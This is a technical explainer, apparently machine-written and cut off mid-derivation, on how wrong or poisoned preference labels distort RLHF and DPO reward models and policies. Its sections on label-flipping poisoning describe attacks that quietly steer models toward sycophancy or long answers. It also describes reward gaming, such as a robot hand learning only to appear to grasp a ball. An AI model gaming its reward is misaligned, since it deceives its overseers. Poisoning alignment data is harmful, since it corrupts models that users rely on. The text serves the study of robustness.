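# Errors and Poisoning in Preference Comparisons: How They Shift What a Model Is Trained Toward, and What Robustness Is Possible

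## What is learned from preference comparisons, and why is it a proxy?

Preference learning is a family of methods that train AI systems, especially large language models, on judgements of which of two outputs is better. It usually comes late in training, after the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and, usually, to imitate example answers. Comparisons then steer the model toward the answers people like. Developers use comparisons partly because, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization*, people often find it easier to compare two answers than to write an expert one.

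A comparison consists of a prompt, two responses, and a label that records which response a labeler preferred. The labeler may be a person or another model. Suppose a user writes, "I've had the flu for three days. Which antibiotic should I ask my doctor for?" Response A explains that antibiotics won't help because they act on bacteria and flu is caused by a virus. Response B goes along with the mistake and recommends amoxicillin.

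Training on a preference comparison pushes up the scores of answers like the one the labeler picked. The effect is the same when the labeler picks the worse answer because of a false belief, a liking for its tone, or a slip of the mouse, since nothing in the data marks that label as an error.

### From labels to a reward

To get from labels to a training signal, developers need an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, named after a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a number $r(x,y)$, the reward, and makes the probability of preferring A to B depend only on the reward gap:

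$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Labelers choose A half the time when the gap is 0, 73% of the time when it is 1, and 95% of the time when it is 3.

Nobody observes $r$, so developers estimate it by maximum likelihood: they look for the function under which the labels they collected were most probable. Writing $y_w$ for the response with the winning label and $y_l$ for the other, they minimise

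$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\sum \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

over all the comparisons. In practice $r$ is a neural network, often a copy of the language model with a last layer that puts out one number instead of text. This network is the reward model.

Suppose 100 labelers see the flu comparison and 70 of them pick A. If $g$ is the reward gap, the loss is $-70\log\sigma(g) - 30\log\sigma(-g)$. Its slope is zero where $\sigma(g) = 0.7$, so the fitted gap is $\log(0.7/0.3)$, about 0.85. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) states the general result that, with unlimited data and an unrestricted function, the best fit is the log-odds of the labels, whatever produced them. If 70 labelers had picked B instead, the fitted gap would be −0.85 and the fit would be equally good.

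The comparisons determine only the differences in reward between responses to the same prompt. Adding 5 to the reward of every response to the flu prompt changes neither these differences nor the likelihood. If an answer to one prompt scores 3 and an answer to another scores 2, the scores therefore don't show which answer is better. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this ambiguity is harmless for training the policy, because two reward functions that differ only by a constant for each prompt have the same optimal policy.

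### From a reward to a policy

A policy is the model seen as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. If developers simply asked for the policy with the highest expected reward, the answer would be one that gives the top-scoring response every time, as Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, note for training without a penalty. So the standard objective charges the policy for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the model as it stood before preference training:

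$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the responses that $\pi$ itself produces. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as $\pi$ moves away from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy near responses on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

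From here on, $\beta$ means this weight on the KL term, so a smaller $\beta$ means stronger optimisation. Wills and colleagues write $\tau$ for the same quantity, as do Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), $\beta$ is the inverse of this weight, so a larger value means stronger optimisation. Formulas from these papers are converted to the notation used here.

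The objective has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. Put everything under one average, $\mathbb{E}_\pi[r - \beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})]$. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximum into a minimum of $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) - r/\beta]$. Now define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $Z(x)$ is the sum of $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)$ over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to one. With this definition the quantity to minimise equals $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The policy has no influence on $Z(x)$, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical. So $\pi^*$ is the optimum: the reference probability times the exponential of reward over $\beta$, normalised.

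For two responses, the formula means that training multiplies the reference odds of A against B by $\exp(g/\beta)$. Suppose A and B are the only possible answers to the flu question, the reference policy gives each half the time, and the fitted gap is the 0.85 from above. At $\beta = 1$ the optimal policy gives A 70% of the time, matching the split among the labelers. At $\beta = 0.5$ it gives A 84% of the time, and at $\beta = 0.1$ it gives A 99.98% of the time, so the model almost never gives the answer that 30 labelers preferred. If 70 of the labels had favoured B instead, the policy at $\beta = 0.1$ would give B 99.98% of the time.

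The reference policy can also outweigh the labels. If it gives B 90% of the time, then at $\beta = 1$ the optimum gives A only 21% of the time, and A overtakes B only once $\beta$ falls below about 0.39. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, work out in general how strongly the reference policy must favour the worse response for the optimum to favour it too.

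Developers cannot compute $Z(x)$ for a real language model, because the sum runs over every possible response. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, therefore approximates $\pi^*$. After fitting the reward model, developers freeze it. The language model then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to raise the score minus the penalty.

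### DPO and best-of-N

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, reaches for the same optimum without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues, who introduced it, start from the formula for $\pi^*$ and solve it for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The awkward term $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same for both responses to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the gap, so the term cancels. What remains is a likelihood in which the policy stands where the reward stood. Write $h(y) = \beta\,\big[\log\pi(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$ for the reward that a policy implies. The loss is then

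$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) = -\sum \log\sigma\big(h(y_w) - h(y_l)\big).$$

Developers can minimise this by ordinary supervised training on the comparisons. Each step raises the probability of the winning response relative to the losing one. The push is strongest on comparisons where the current policy's ordering disagrees with the label, including mislabelled comparisons that contradict the rest of the data.

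RLHF and DPO do not always produce equally good policies. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) prove that with unlimited data and perfect optimisation, both methods reach the true optimum if the reward model can represent the true reward and the language model can represent the best policy. If only the language model falls short, RLHF does at least as well as DPO and sometimes strictly better, while DPO does at least as well as RLHF if only the reward model falls short. The two models can differ greatly in size in practice. Shi and colleagues cite OpenAI's InstructGPT, which paired a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy.

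DPO and reward modelling also differ when data are limited. Shi and colleagues construct a task with $d$ features, of which only $k$ affect the reward. After $n$ comparisons, DPO's estimation error is at least of order $d/n$, while the error of a reward model fitted to exploit this sparsity reaches roughly $k\log d/n$.

Yang and colleagues argue for a stricter condition, that RLHF and DPO are equivalent only if the RLHF optimum favours the better response in every comparison. This seems too strong. If labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, 30 of the 100 labels in the flu example go to B. The DPO loss is then lowest where the policy's odds have changed by a factor of exactly $\exp(g/\beta)$, which is the RLHF optimum even when that optimum still favours B. DPO keeps shifting the odds without limit only when all the labels for a pair agree, and in that case a freely fitted reward gap also grows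 without limit.

Best-of-N draws N responses from the reference policy and returns the one that the reward model scores highest, with no further training. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact distribution of the returned response. When no two responses tie, the probability of returning $y$ is $F(y)^N - F^-(y)^N$, where $F(y)$ is the chance that a single draw scores no higher than $y$ and $F^-(y)$ is the chance that it scores strictly lower. In the paper's example of two equally likely responses, the lower-scoring one is returned only if all N draws produce it, which has probability $1/2^N$. For the flu question, best-of-N therefore returns A more than 99% of the time at N = 7.

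Only the order of the scores enters this formula. A fitted gap of 0.01 in B's favour makes B win just as often as a gap of 5 would, whereas under the KL-penalised optimum the size of the gap determines how much B's probability rises relative to A's. Small errors that reverse a ranking are therefore worse for best-of-N than for the penalised optimum, and large errors that preserve the ranking do not affect best-of-N. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) notes that, for a fixed N, best-of-N cannot in general be guaranteed to approximate the penalised optimum. According to *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026), best-of-N multiplies the reference probability by $N F(y)^{N-1}$ when rewards vary continuously, which matches the exponential formula only if the reward is proportional to $\log F$, up to a constant.

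Researchers often compare the methods by how much KL divergence each one produces, and for best-of-N many have used the formula $\log N - (N-1)/N$. Beirami and colleagues show that this is an upper bound. In the two-response example, the true divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. For long texts, each of which has a tiny probability, the formula is close to the true divergence as long as N is not too large.

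### Goodhart's law

All three procedures optimise the fitted reward, or an equivalent implicit in the policy. The fitted reward is a proxy for what people want. An old warning about optimising proxies comes from a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, in which the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) credit the familiar modern formulation, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," to Keith Hoskin in 1996.

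*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that the slogan covers, and all four occur in preference learning.

In the *regressional* form, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy score also selects for noise that raises the score. Any reward model's scores depend partly on who happened to label which responses, and the top-scoring response is likely to be both good and overrated. Gao and colleagues give the size of the effect when quality and noise are independent and normally distributed. If the two have equal variance, a response that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point above average in quality. Under those assumptions, more optimisation still improves quality, but by less than it raises the proxy score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest form to beat, since one can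 use Bayes' rule to discount high scores in advance.

The *extremal* case occurs when optimisation pushes into a region where the old relationship between the proxy and true quality no longer holds. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. Suppose the longer response was always better in the data. The reward model learns to score longer answers higher at any length, and the policy keeps lengthening its answers past the point where length helps. They had seen trained models do this, producing very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. When true quality rises and then falls under optimisation, as it did in their experiments, they suspect that this mechanism, rather than noise, is the cause.

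In the *causal* case, the proxy and the goal are correlated, but changing the proxy does not change the goal. For example, informative answers may be both longer and better, even though length itself does not improve them. The reward model still learns length as a feature, so a policy can earn more reward by padding its answers without adding information. This padding doesn't help even from the first extra sentence, whereas in the extremal case added length stops helping only after a while.

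In the *adversarial* case, someone with other goals exploits the proxy. For example, a labeler who knows that the developer will train on the fitted reward can favour responses that mention a certain brand in every comparison. Gao and colleagues apply the term to a policy that manipulates its own reward model. In 2022, they thought this was beyond the GPT-3 models they were using but plausible for more capable ones.

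### Three gaps between the fitted reward and what people want

Labels can misstate preferences. Gao and colleagues measured the mismatch between the reward model and the labels, but not any mismatch between the labels and what the labelers intended. Their example of the second mismatch is a simulated robot hand trained on human feedback. The labelers wanted it to grasp a ball, but they rewarded it when it only appeared to, so it learned to do that.

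The model may also be unable to express the preferences because of its form, even when every label is sincere. If each response has a score, then for any three responses A, B and C, the score differences A − B, B − C and C − A must sum to zero. Wills and colleagues measure how badly preferences break this rule and prove that it holds for every three responses exactly when the Bradley-Terry model holds. Circular preferences break the rule, but preferences that rank the responses consistently can break it too.

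Suppose labelers choose A over B 70% of the time, B over C 70% of the time, and A over C 70% of the time. The ranking is clearly A, B, C. But in the Bradley-Terry model, a 70% preference corresponds to a score gap of 0.85. Two such gaps add up to 1.69, which means labelers should choose A over C 84% of the time. No assignment of scores fits all three figures, so a larger network does not help. According to *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026), the fit produces the closest Bradley-Terry approximation, as measured by KL divergence. With equal numbers of the three comparisons, that approximation predicts 64%, 64% and 76%. The ranking is still correct here, but every gap is wrong, and a small $\beta$ magnifies gaps.

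The data may also not cover the responses that the policy later produces. Nobody compared A or B with a third response that praises the user's question, recommends amoxicillin and adds a reassuring paragraph about side effects. The reward model still scores that response, by extrapolating from features it shares with responses that labelers saw. Theorists often assume that the data's coverage is sufficient. Kusaka and colleagues, for instance, assume that if two reward functions in their model class agree on every comparison in the data, they agree everywhere, up to a constant per prompt. In practice, the KL penalty offers some protection by keeping the policy near responses like those in the data, but this protection weakens as $\beta$ shrinks.

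### Where bad labels come from

A label for B in the flu comparison can have at least four origins.

A random flip occurs when a labeler means to choose response A but clicks B. The term covers only errors that are equally likely whichever response is better, so over many comparisons they do not consistently favor one kind of response.

A bias that labelers share shifts the reward model in a consistent direction. If many labelers believe that antibiotics cure flu, or favor answers that agree with the user, they will honestly report preferring the answer that fits their bias. Collecting more labels from the same people reinforces the bias in the reward model instead of correcting it.

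Strategic misreporting occurs when labelers knowingly report preferences they don't hold in order to influence the resulting model. For example, a labeler who mildly prefers blunt answers and expects everyone else to reward politeness may mark the blunter response as better every time, even when they prefer the polite one, to pull the average back toward bluntness. These labelers have a legitimate stake in the model, and the developer wants to count their preferences, but they are trying to make those preferences count for more.

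A poisoner is an attacker who wants training to converge to a particular behaviour, called the target policy, and whose wishes the developer has no reason to count. Researchers have shown in experiments that poisoning attacks can work on language models. Whether someone is a poisoner or a strategic labeler depends on whose preferences are supposed to matter, and the labels alone may not reveal which they are.

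Attackers also differ in what they can change. Kusaka and colleagues study an attacker who works as a labeler and can change labels but not prompts or responses. They argue that this is the most realistic threat. Nika and colleagues study data injection, in which the attacker adds new comparisons to an existing dataset. This gives the attacker more freedom, because the new comparisons can use prompts and responses that the original data never contained.

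Shifting the fitted gap takes fewer changed labels than added ones. The flu comparison has 100 labels, 70 for A and 30 for B. Changing 20 labels from A to B makes the split 50–50 and reduces the fitted gap to zero. Someone who can only add labels needs 40 new ones for B to do the same, because the 70 labels for A remain. A "poisoning rate" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the attacker changed labels or added comparisons.

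## What do wrong labels do to the fitted reward and to the best policy under it?

With only two possible responses, the fitted gap $\ln(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is the share of labels for A, can go straight into the formula for the optimum:

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

At $\beta = 1$, each response's probability is its reference probability times its share of the labels, rescaled so that the two probabilities add up to one. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) gives this case and points out that a response with reference probability zero stays at zero, however many labelers prefer it.

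Suppose 80 of the 100 labelers in the flu comparison had picked A, and the reference policy produces A and B equally often. The fitted reward gap is then 1.39, and at $\beta = 0.1$ the best policy favors A over B by about a million to one.

Wrong labels affect this formula only through $p$. With equal reference odds, the policy favours A whenever $p$ is above one half. If the reference policy gives A only 10% of the time, the trained policy favours A only when A wins more than 90% of the labels at $\beta = 1$, but at $\beta = 0.1$ the threshold is only about 55.5%. Under strong optimisation, the threshold is therefore close to one half for almost any reference policy.

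### Random flips shrink the gap

Suppose random flips reverse each label with probability $\varepsilon$. A label for A can then arise in two ways: the labeler preferred A and no flip occurred, or the labeler preferred B and a flip occurred. The share of labels for A becomes

$$\tilde p = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p).$$

*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) uses this noise model and notes that it changes the log-odds of the labels, the quantity that training fits. It then builds a corrected loss.

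Subtracting one half from both sides gives $\tilde p - \tfrac12 = (1-2\varepsilon)(p - \tfrac12)$. If $\varepsilon$ is below one half, flips move the share closer to an even split but don't change which response has the majority. At exactly one half, the labels carry no information, and above one half, the majority reverses.

The gap does not shrink in proportion, however. With 10% flips:

| Labelers who prefer A | Gap without flips | Labels for A after flips | Gap after flips | Part of the gap that remains |
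|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 58% | 0.32 | 80% |
| 80% | 1.39 | 74% | 1.05 | 75% |
| 95% | 2.94 | 86% | 1.82 | 62% |
| 99% | 4.60 | 89.2% | 2.11 | 46% |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 89.9% | 2.19 | 32% |

Flipped labels shrink the fitted reward gap most when the preference is strong, because a large gap depends on labels for B being rare. If 99.9% of labelers prefer A, one label in a thousand goes to B, and a 10% flip rate raises that to about 101 in a thousand. Even if everyone prefers A, a flip rate of $\varepsilon$ sends that share of the labels to B, so the fitted gap cannot exceed $\ln((1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon)$. That cap is 2.20 at a flip rate of 10% and 4.60 at 1%.

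Under strong optimisation and equal reference odds, this shrinkage has little effect on the best policy. With 80% of labelers for A, 10% flips and $\beta = 0.1$, the optimum still gives A more than 99.99% of the time. The effect is much larger when the reference policy favours the worse response and the penalty for departing from that policy is heavy. Suppose A is a refusal to give dangerous instructions, 99.9% of labelers prefer it, and the reference policy refuses 1% of the time. At $\beta = 1$, the optimum refuses 91% of the time with clean labels and 8% of the time with a tenth of them flipped. The fitted reward still ranks the refusal first after the flips, but by too little to offset the reference policy's low refusal rate.

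These figures also require enough labels for the observed share to match the expected one. If five people label a pair on which 80% of the population prefers A, most of the five labels will favor B about 6% of the time. If each label has a 10% chance of being flipped, this rises to about 11%.

*Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) shows that clear preferences give a tighter bound on regret, the true reward a policy loses compared with the best choice. The bound applies to a policy that always gives the response the reward model scores highest. With no assumption about how clear the preferences are, it grows with the cube root of the reward model's mean squared error. If the best response wins by a clear margin on most prompts, the exponent rises from one third toward one. Ignoring constants, a squared error of 0.001 then gives a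 bound near 0.001 instead of 0.1. Flipping labels at random with probability $\varepsilon$ multiplies every margin by $1-2\varepsilon$, making preferences less clear and weakening the condition for the tighter bound.

### Flips that depend on the pair

Random flips are fairly safe because they affect every comparison at the same rate, but real mistakes probably cluster on hard comparisons. If labelers mislabel a certain kind of pair 60% of the time, the majority label on those pairs is wrong, even if only a few percent of labels in the whole dataset are.

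Uneven flips can do damage without reversing any majority, because a reward model scores all responses with the same parameters. For example, a reward might have two features, correctness and length. Half the comparisons pair a correct short answer with a wrong long one, and the other half pair a correct long answer with a wrong short one. Labelers prefer the correct answer 80% of the time in both halves, so the fitted weights are 1.39 for correctness and zero for length.

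Now suppose that 40% of the labels in the first half are reversed, perhaps because the long wrong answers look thorough, and none in the second half. The correct answer still wins in both halves, with 56% of the labels in the first and 80% in the second. The reward gaps that fit these labels are 0.24 and 1.39, and the only weights that produce both are 0.81 for correctness and 0.57 for length. If a long and a short answer are both correct, their true rewards are equal, but the fitted reward favours the long one by 0.57. At $\beta = 0.1$, with equal reference odds, the optimal policy then gives the long answer 99.7% of the time. The same number of flips spread evenly over both halves would have left the weight on length at zero.

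Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, introduced errors of this kind into Anthropic's dataset of conversations with an AI assistant. They reversed 6.56% of the labels in one training set of 15,000 comparisons to favour longer responses, and 4.17% in another to favour sycophantic responses, which agree with or flatter the user. Random flips at these rates would shrink small reward gaps by about 13% and 8%. When the flips all favour one trait, they give the reward model evidence that length or sycophancy is valuable in itself.

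### Directed corruption subtracts from the share

When every changed label moves from A to B, $p$ falls by the fraction of labels changed. The table assumes the 80–20 split before any changes, equal reference odds, and $\beta = 0.1$. For random flips, it gives the expected share.

| Labels changed, of 100 | Share for A, random flips | Policy gives A | Share for A, directed corruption | Policy gives A |
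|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74% | over 99.9% | 70% | over 99.9% |
| 25 | 65% | 99.8% | 55% | 88% |
| 30 | 62% | 99.3% | 50% | 50% |
| 35 | 59% | 97% | 45% | 12% |
| 45 | 53% | 77% | 35% | 0.2% |

Random flips have less effect than directed corruption because some of them cancel. Of 35 random flips, about 28 change a label from A to B and 7 change one from B to A, so A loses about 21 labels on net. With directed corruption, all 35 flips go against A, and it loses 35 labels.

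The directed column also shows that the policy's behaviour can be a poor guide to the state of the data. After 20 changed labels the policy still gives A 98% of the time, so a developer who looked only at its answers would see almost nothing wrong. Fifteen more changes bring A down to 12%. At $\beta = 0.1$, a changed label has almost no effect while A is far ahead, but moves the policy by about ten percentage points when the labels are close to a tie. At $\beta = 1$, each changed label lowers the probability of A by exactly one percentage point.

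### What one flip does to a model with many features

The two-feature example generalises to a linear reward, $r(x,y) = \phi\cdot\psi(x,y)$, where $\psi$ is a list of features of the response and $\phi$ holds their weights. For a comparison between A and B, the difference in features is $z = \psi(x,A) - \psi(x,B)$, and the fitted gap is $g = \phi\cdot z$.

If the label favours A, the loss on this comparison is $-\log\sigma(g)$, and its gradient with respect to $\phi$ is $-\sigma(-g)\,z$. If the label favours B, the loss is $-\log\sigma(-g)$ and the gradient is $\sigma(g)\,z$. Changing the label from A to B therefore adds

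$$\sigma(g)\,z + \sigma(-g)\,z = z$$

to the gradient, because $\sigma(g)$ and $\sigma(-g)$ always sum to one. The weights have dropped out. Whatever the model currently believes about A and B, the flip adds the same fixed vector, the features of the old winner minus those of the old loser.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, prove this identity for linear reward models and for DPO with a log-linear policy, where the fixed vector is $\beta z$. For a neural network, the difference between the gradients of the two rewards replaces $z$. That difference changes with the parameters, so the shift is exact at the current parameters but no longer fixed. They also caution that in RLHF the identity covers only the fitting of the reward model. The effect on the policy depends on the optimisation that follows.

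The next step is from the gradient to the fitted weights. Before the flip, the total gradient is zero at the fitted weights $\hat\phi$. After the flip it is $z$ at that point, so the minimum must lie somewhere else. How far away it lies depends on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which measures how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. For this loss it is

$$H = \sum_i \sigma(g_i)\,\sigma(-g_i)\,z_i z_i^{\top},$$

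with one term for each comparison. The weights have to move until the change in the gradient cancels $z$. To first order that means

$$\tilde\phi - \hat\phi \approx -H^{-1}z.$$

For any other pair of responses, with feature difference $u$, the fitted gap then changes by about $-u^{\top}H^{-1}z$. A wrong label can therefore change the fitted gap for correctly labelled pairs and for pairs that nobody compared. To first order, the gap stays the same only if this product is zero.

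When several labels change, their vectors add up. Directed corruption that favours long answers adds many vectors that point the same way along the length feature. Random flips mostly add vectors in proportion to what the model has already learned, because responses that usually win have more wins to lose to flips. When the gaps are small, the expected sum moves the weights from $\phi$ to about $(1-2\varepsilon)\phi$, the same shrinkage as in the two-response case.

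Yang, Xu and Lai give a firm bound as well as the approximation. If the loss curves upward at a rate of at least $\kappa$ in every direction, the distance from the old weights to the new minimum is at most the length of the new gradient at the old weights, divided by $\kappa$. They observe that in DPO a smaller $\beta$ reduces each flip's effect on the gradient, since the vector is $\beta z$. But the policy's parameters move further as $\beta$ shrinks, in proportion to $1/\beta$, because the curvature that the comparisons supply falls with $\beta^2$. The exception is when the extra quadratic penalty in their objective dominates that curvature. The $1/\beta$ scaling agrees with the exponent in the two-response formula.

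The inverse-Hessian formula is an old tool from robust statistics, called an influence function. Min and colleagues apply it to a reward model built on Llama-3-8B to estimate how each comparison affects the model's loss on a trusted validation set. Their model has 42 million trainable parameters, too many to invert the Hessian directly, so they approximate the inverse and compress each gradient to about 65,000 numbers. The derivation assumes a strongly convex loss, which neural networks do not have, so for them the formula can indicate which labels matter but cannot predict their effects exactly.

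### Why thin coverage is fragile

If all $n$ labels compare the same pair, the Hessian is a single number, $n\,p(1-p)$, and flipping one label should move the reward gap by about $1/(n\,p(1-p))$.

With 100 labels split 80–20, the approximation gives a drop of 0.063 in the reward gap when one label is flipped. The exact drop is 0.06, from 1.39 to 1.32, because the split becomes 79–21. With four labels split 3–1, one flip makes the split 2–2, and the gap falls from 1.10 to 0. The approximation gives a drop of 1.33 here because it overshoots when a single label is a large part of the data. At $\beta = 0.1$ and equal reference odds, the flip among 100 labels leaves A's probability under the best policy above 99.99%, while the flip among four lowers it from 99.998% to 50%.

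Even in a large dataset, a few wrong labels can shift a fitted weight a lot. The Hessian sums the curvature that each comparison contributes in each direction, so the total is small in directions that few comparisons touch. A hundred thousand comparisons about cooking and travel do little to determine the weight on a feature that appears only in questions about drug interactions. If only four comparisons involve that feature, its weight is about as robust to wrong labels as one fitted to a four-label dataset.

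In the extreme case, the fitted gap between two items' scores is infinite. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) uses Lester Ford's 1957 result that, when each item has its own score, all the fitted scores are finite unless the items can be split into two groups such that every comparison between the groups went the same way. If there is such a split, the fitted probability that an item in the winning group beats one in the losing group can be 1, which requires an infinite gap. The simplest example is a pair with a single label and no other information, where flipping the label changes the gap from plus infinity to minus infinity.

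Two things prevent this in practice. Developers can add a penalty on large scores, which *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists as a standard way to guarantee a finite answer. And a reward model shares its parameters across prompts, so the scores for a pair with only one label also depend on the labels of pairs with similar features. A wrong label can therefore distort the scores of similar pairs. Fang and colleagues report that when items have separate scores, the largest error in any score depends on how well the comparisons connect the items, as well as on how many comparisons there are.

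Removing a few votes can overturn a small lead even when data is plentiful. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader of a Bradley-Terry ranking. On data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between the answers of two language models, removing 2 of 57,477 votes was enough. The new leader, GPT-4-1106-preview, had taken part in more match-ups than any other model. On MT-bench, where experts judged answers to 80 carefully designed questions, changing the leader required removing 92 of 3,355 votes. They picked the votes using a first-order approximation and confirmed the changes by refitting the ranking exactly, but the search can miss smaller sets.

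Both of the decisive Arena votes were upsets, in which GPT-4-1106-preview lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Such votes have so much influence because each label contributes $\sigma(-g)z$ to the gradient. This contribution is close to zero when the label agrees with a large fitted gap but almost all of $z$ when the label is an upset, so removing an upset changes the gradient much more.

Swapping two nearly equal options at the top of a ranking does little harm, because the one wrongly placed first is almost as good. Wrong labels are more dangerous where there are few comparisons, since one or two can erase a strong, correct preference.

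### Preferences near 0 or 1

Many of a reward model's predictions are about pairs that no one compared. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, examine how sensitive those predictions are to the preferences the model learned.

Suppose that labelers compared A with C and C with B, but never A with B. In the Bradley-Terry model the reward gaps add, so the odds multiply. Writing $p_{AC}$ for the probability that A beats C, and likewise for the others,

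$$p_{AB} = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{(1-p_{AC})(1-p_{CB})}{p_{AC}\,p_{CB}}}.$$

In their example A beats C 99% of the time and C beats B 2% of the time. Two models learn the second figure exactly and miss the first by about one percentage point, in opposite directions: one puts it at 0.9999 and the other at 0.9801. For the pair that nobody compared, the formula gives a probability of about 0.995 that A beats B under one model and 0.50 under the other. (The paper prints 0.96 for the first of these, but its own equation gives 0.995, so the contrast is somewhat larger than the authors report.)

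This happens because C is a poor response that both A and B beat almost every time. The gap between A and B is then the difference between their gaps over C, which are large and therefore hard to estimate precisely. A change in probability from 0.9801 to 0.9999 is small, but it multiplies the odds by about 200.

Xu and Kankanhalli prove that the problem extends beyond the Bradley-Terry model. In any model where preference depends smoothly on a difference of scores and approaches certainty as the difference grows, the predicted probability can change arbitrarily fast as a learned probability nears 0 or 1. For Bradley-Terry, they calculate that if every combination of the two learned probabilities were equally likely, the prediction would change more than twice as fast as $p_{AC}$ for about 7% of combinations, and more than ten times as fast for about 0.3%. The sensitive combinations are rare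 unless lopsided preferences are common, as they may well be in safety data, where one response is plainly unacceptable.

A further experiment tested for the effect in a trained model, using DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct on invented preferences among dogs, cats and birds. The first animal beat the second in 99% of the comparisons, the rate at which the second beat the third varied from 0 to 100%, and no comparison set the first against the third. The rate at which the trained model chose the first over the third swung from near 0 to near 1 over comparatively small changes in the data. This only partly supports the theory, because some of the large swings fell outside the regions where the formula predicts them. The paper suggests that the model's existing biases or difficulties in optimisation may be the cause. The experiment also measured how often the policy gave each answer, and the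 exponent $1/\beta$ would sharpen a swing in that frequency even for a pair that the data covered.

They conclude that developers face a trade-off between representing near-certain preferences, which makes the model's other predictions fragile, and weakening those preferences to gain robustness. Random label flips weaken strong preferences unintentionally, and because flips shrink large gaps more than small ones, they can even reverse the order of two responses. Suppose A beats C 99% of the time, B beats a fourth response D 90% of the time, and D beats C 90% of the time. Nobody compares A with B. The odds for A over C are 99, and the odds for B over C are $9 \times 9 = 81$, so A should beat B 55% of the time.

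Randomly flipping 10% of the labels lowers the 99% to 89.2% and each 90% to 82%. The odds for A over C fall from 99 to 8.3, while those for B over C fall only from 81 to 20.8. The fitted reward now gives B a 72% chance of beating A, although every direct comparison still favours the right response. If A and B are the only possible answers and the reference policy gives them equal probability, then at $\beta = 0.1$ clean labels lead to a policy that gives A 88% of the time, while the flipped labels lead to one that gives B 99.99% of the time.

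## How does a shared bias among honest labelers become a behaviour of the model?

A bias that honest labelers share affects the fitted reward in the same way as directed corruption. The best-studied case is sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a false belief the user has expressed, as response B does in the flu comparison.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) traces this bias from the labels to the reward and then to the policy. The paper's β is the inverse of the penalty weight used here, and the formulas below convert it.

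### How a reward gap changes the rate of a behaviour

It is easier to begin with the policy and take the reward as given. Let $g(x,y)$ be 1 if a response shows some behaviour and 0 if it doesn't, so that the average of $g$ under a policy is the share of responses that show it. The KL-penalised optimum multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}/Z$. The share after training is therefore

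$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[g\,e^{r/\beta}\big]}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big].$$

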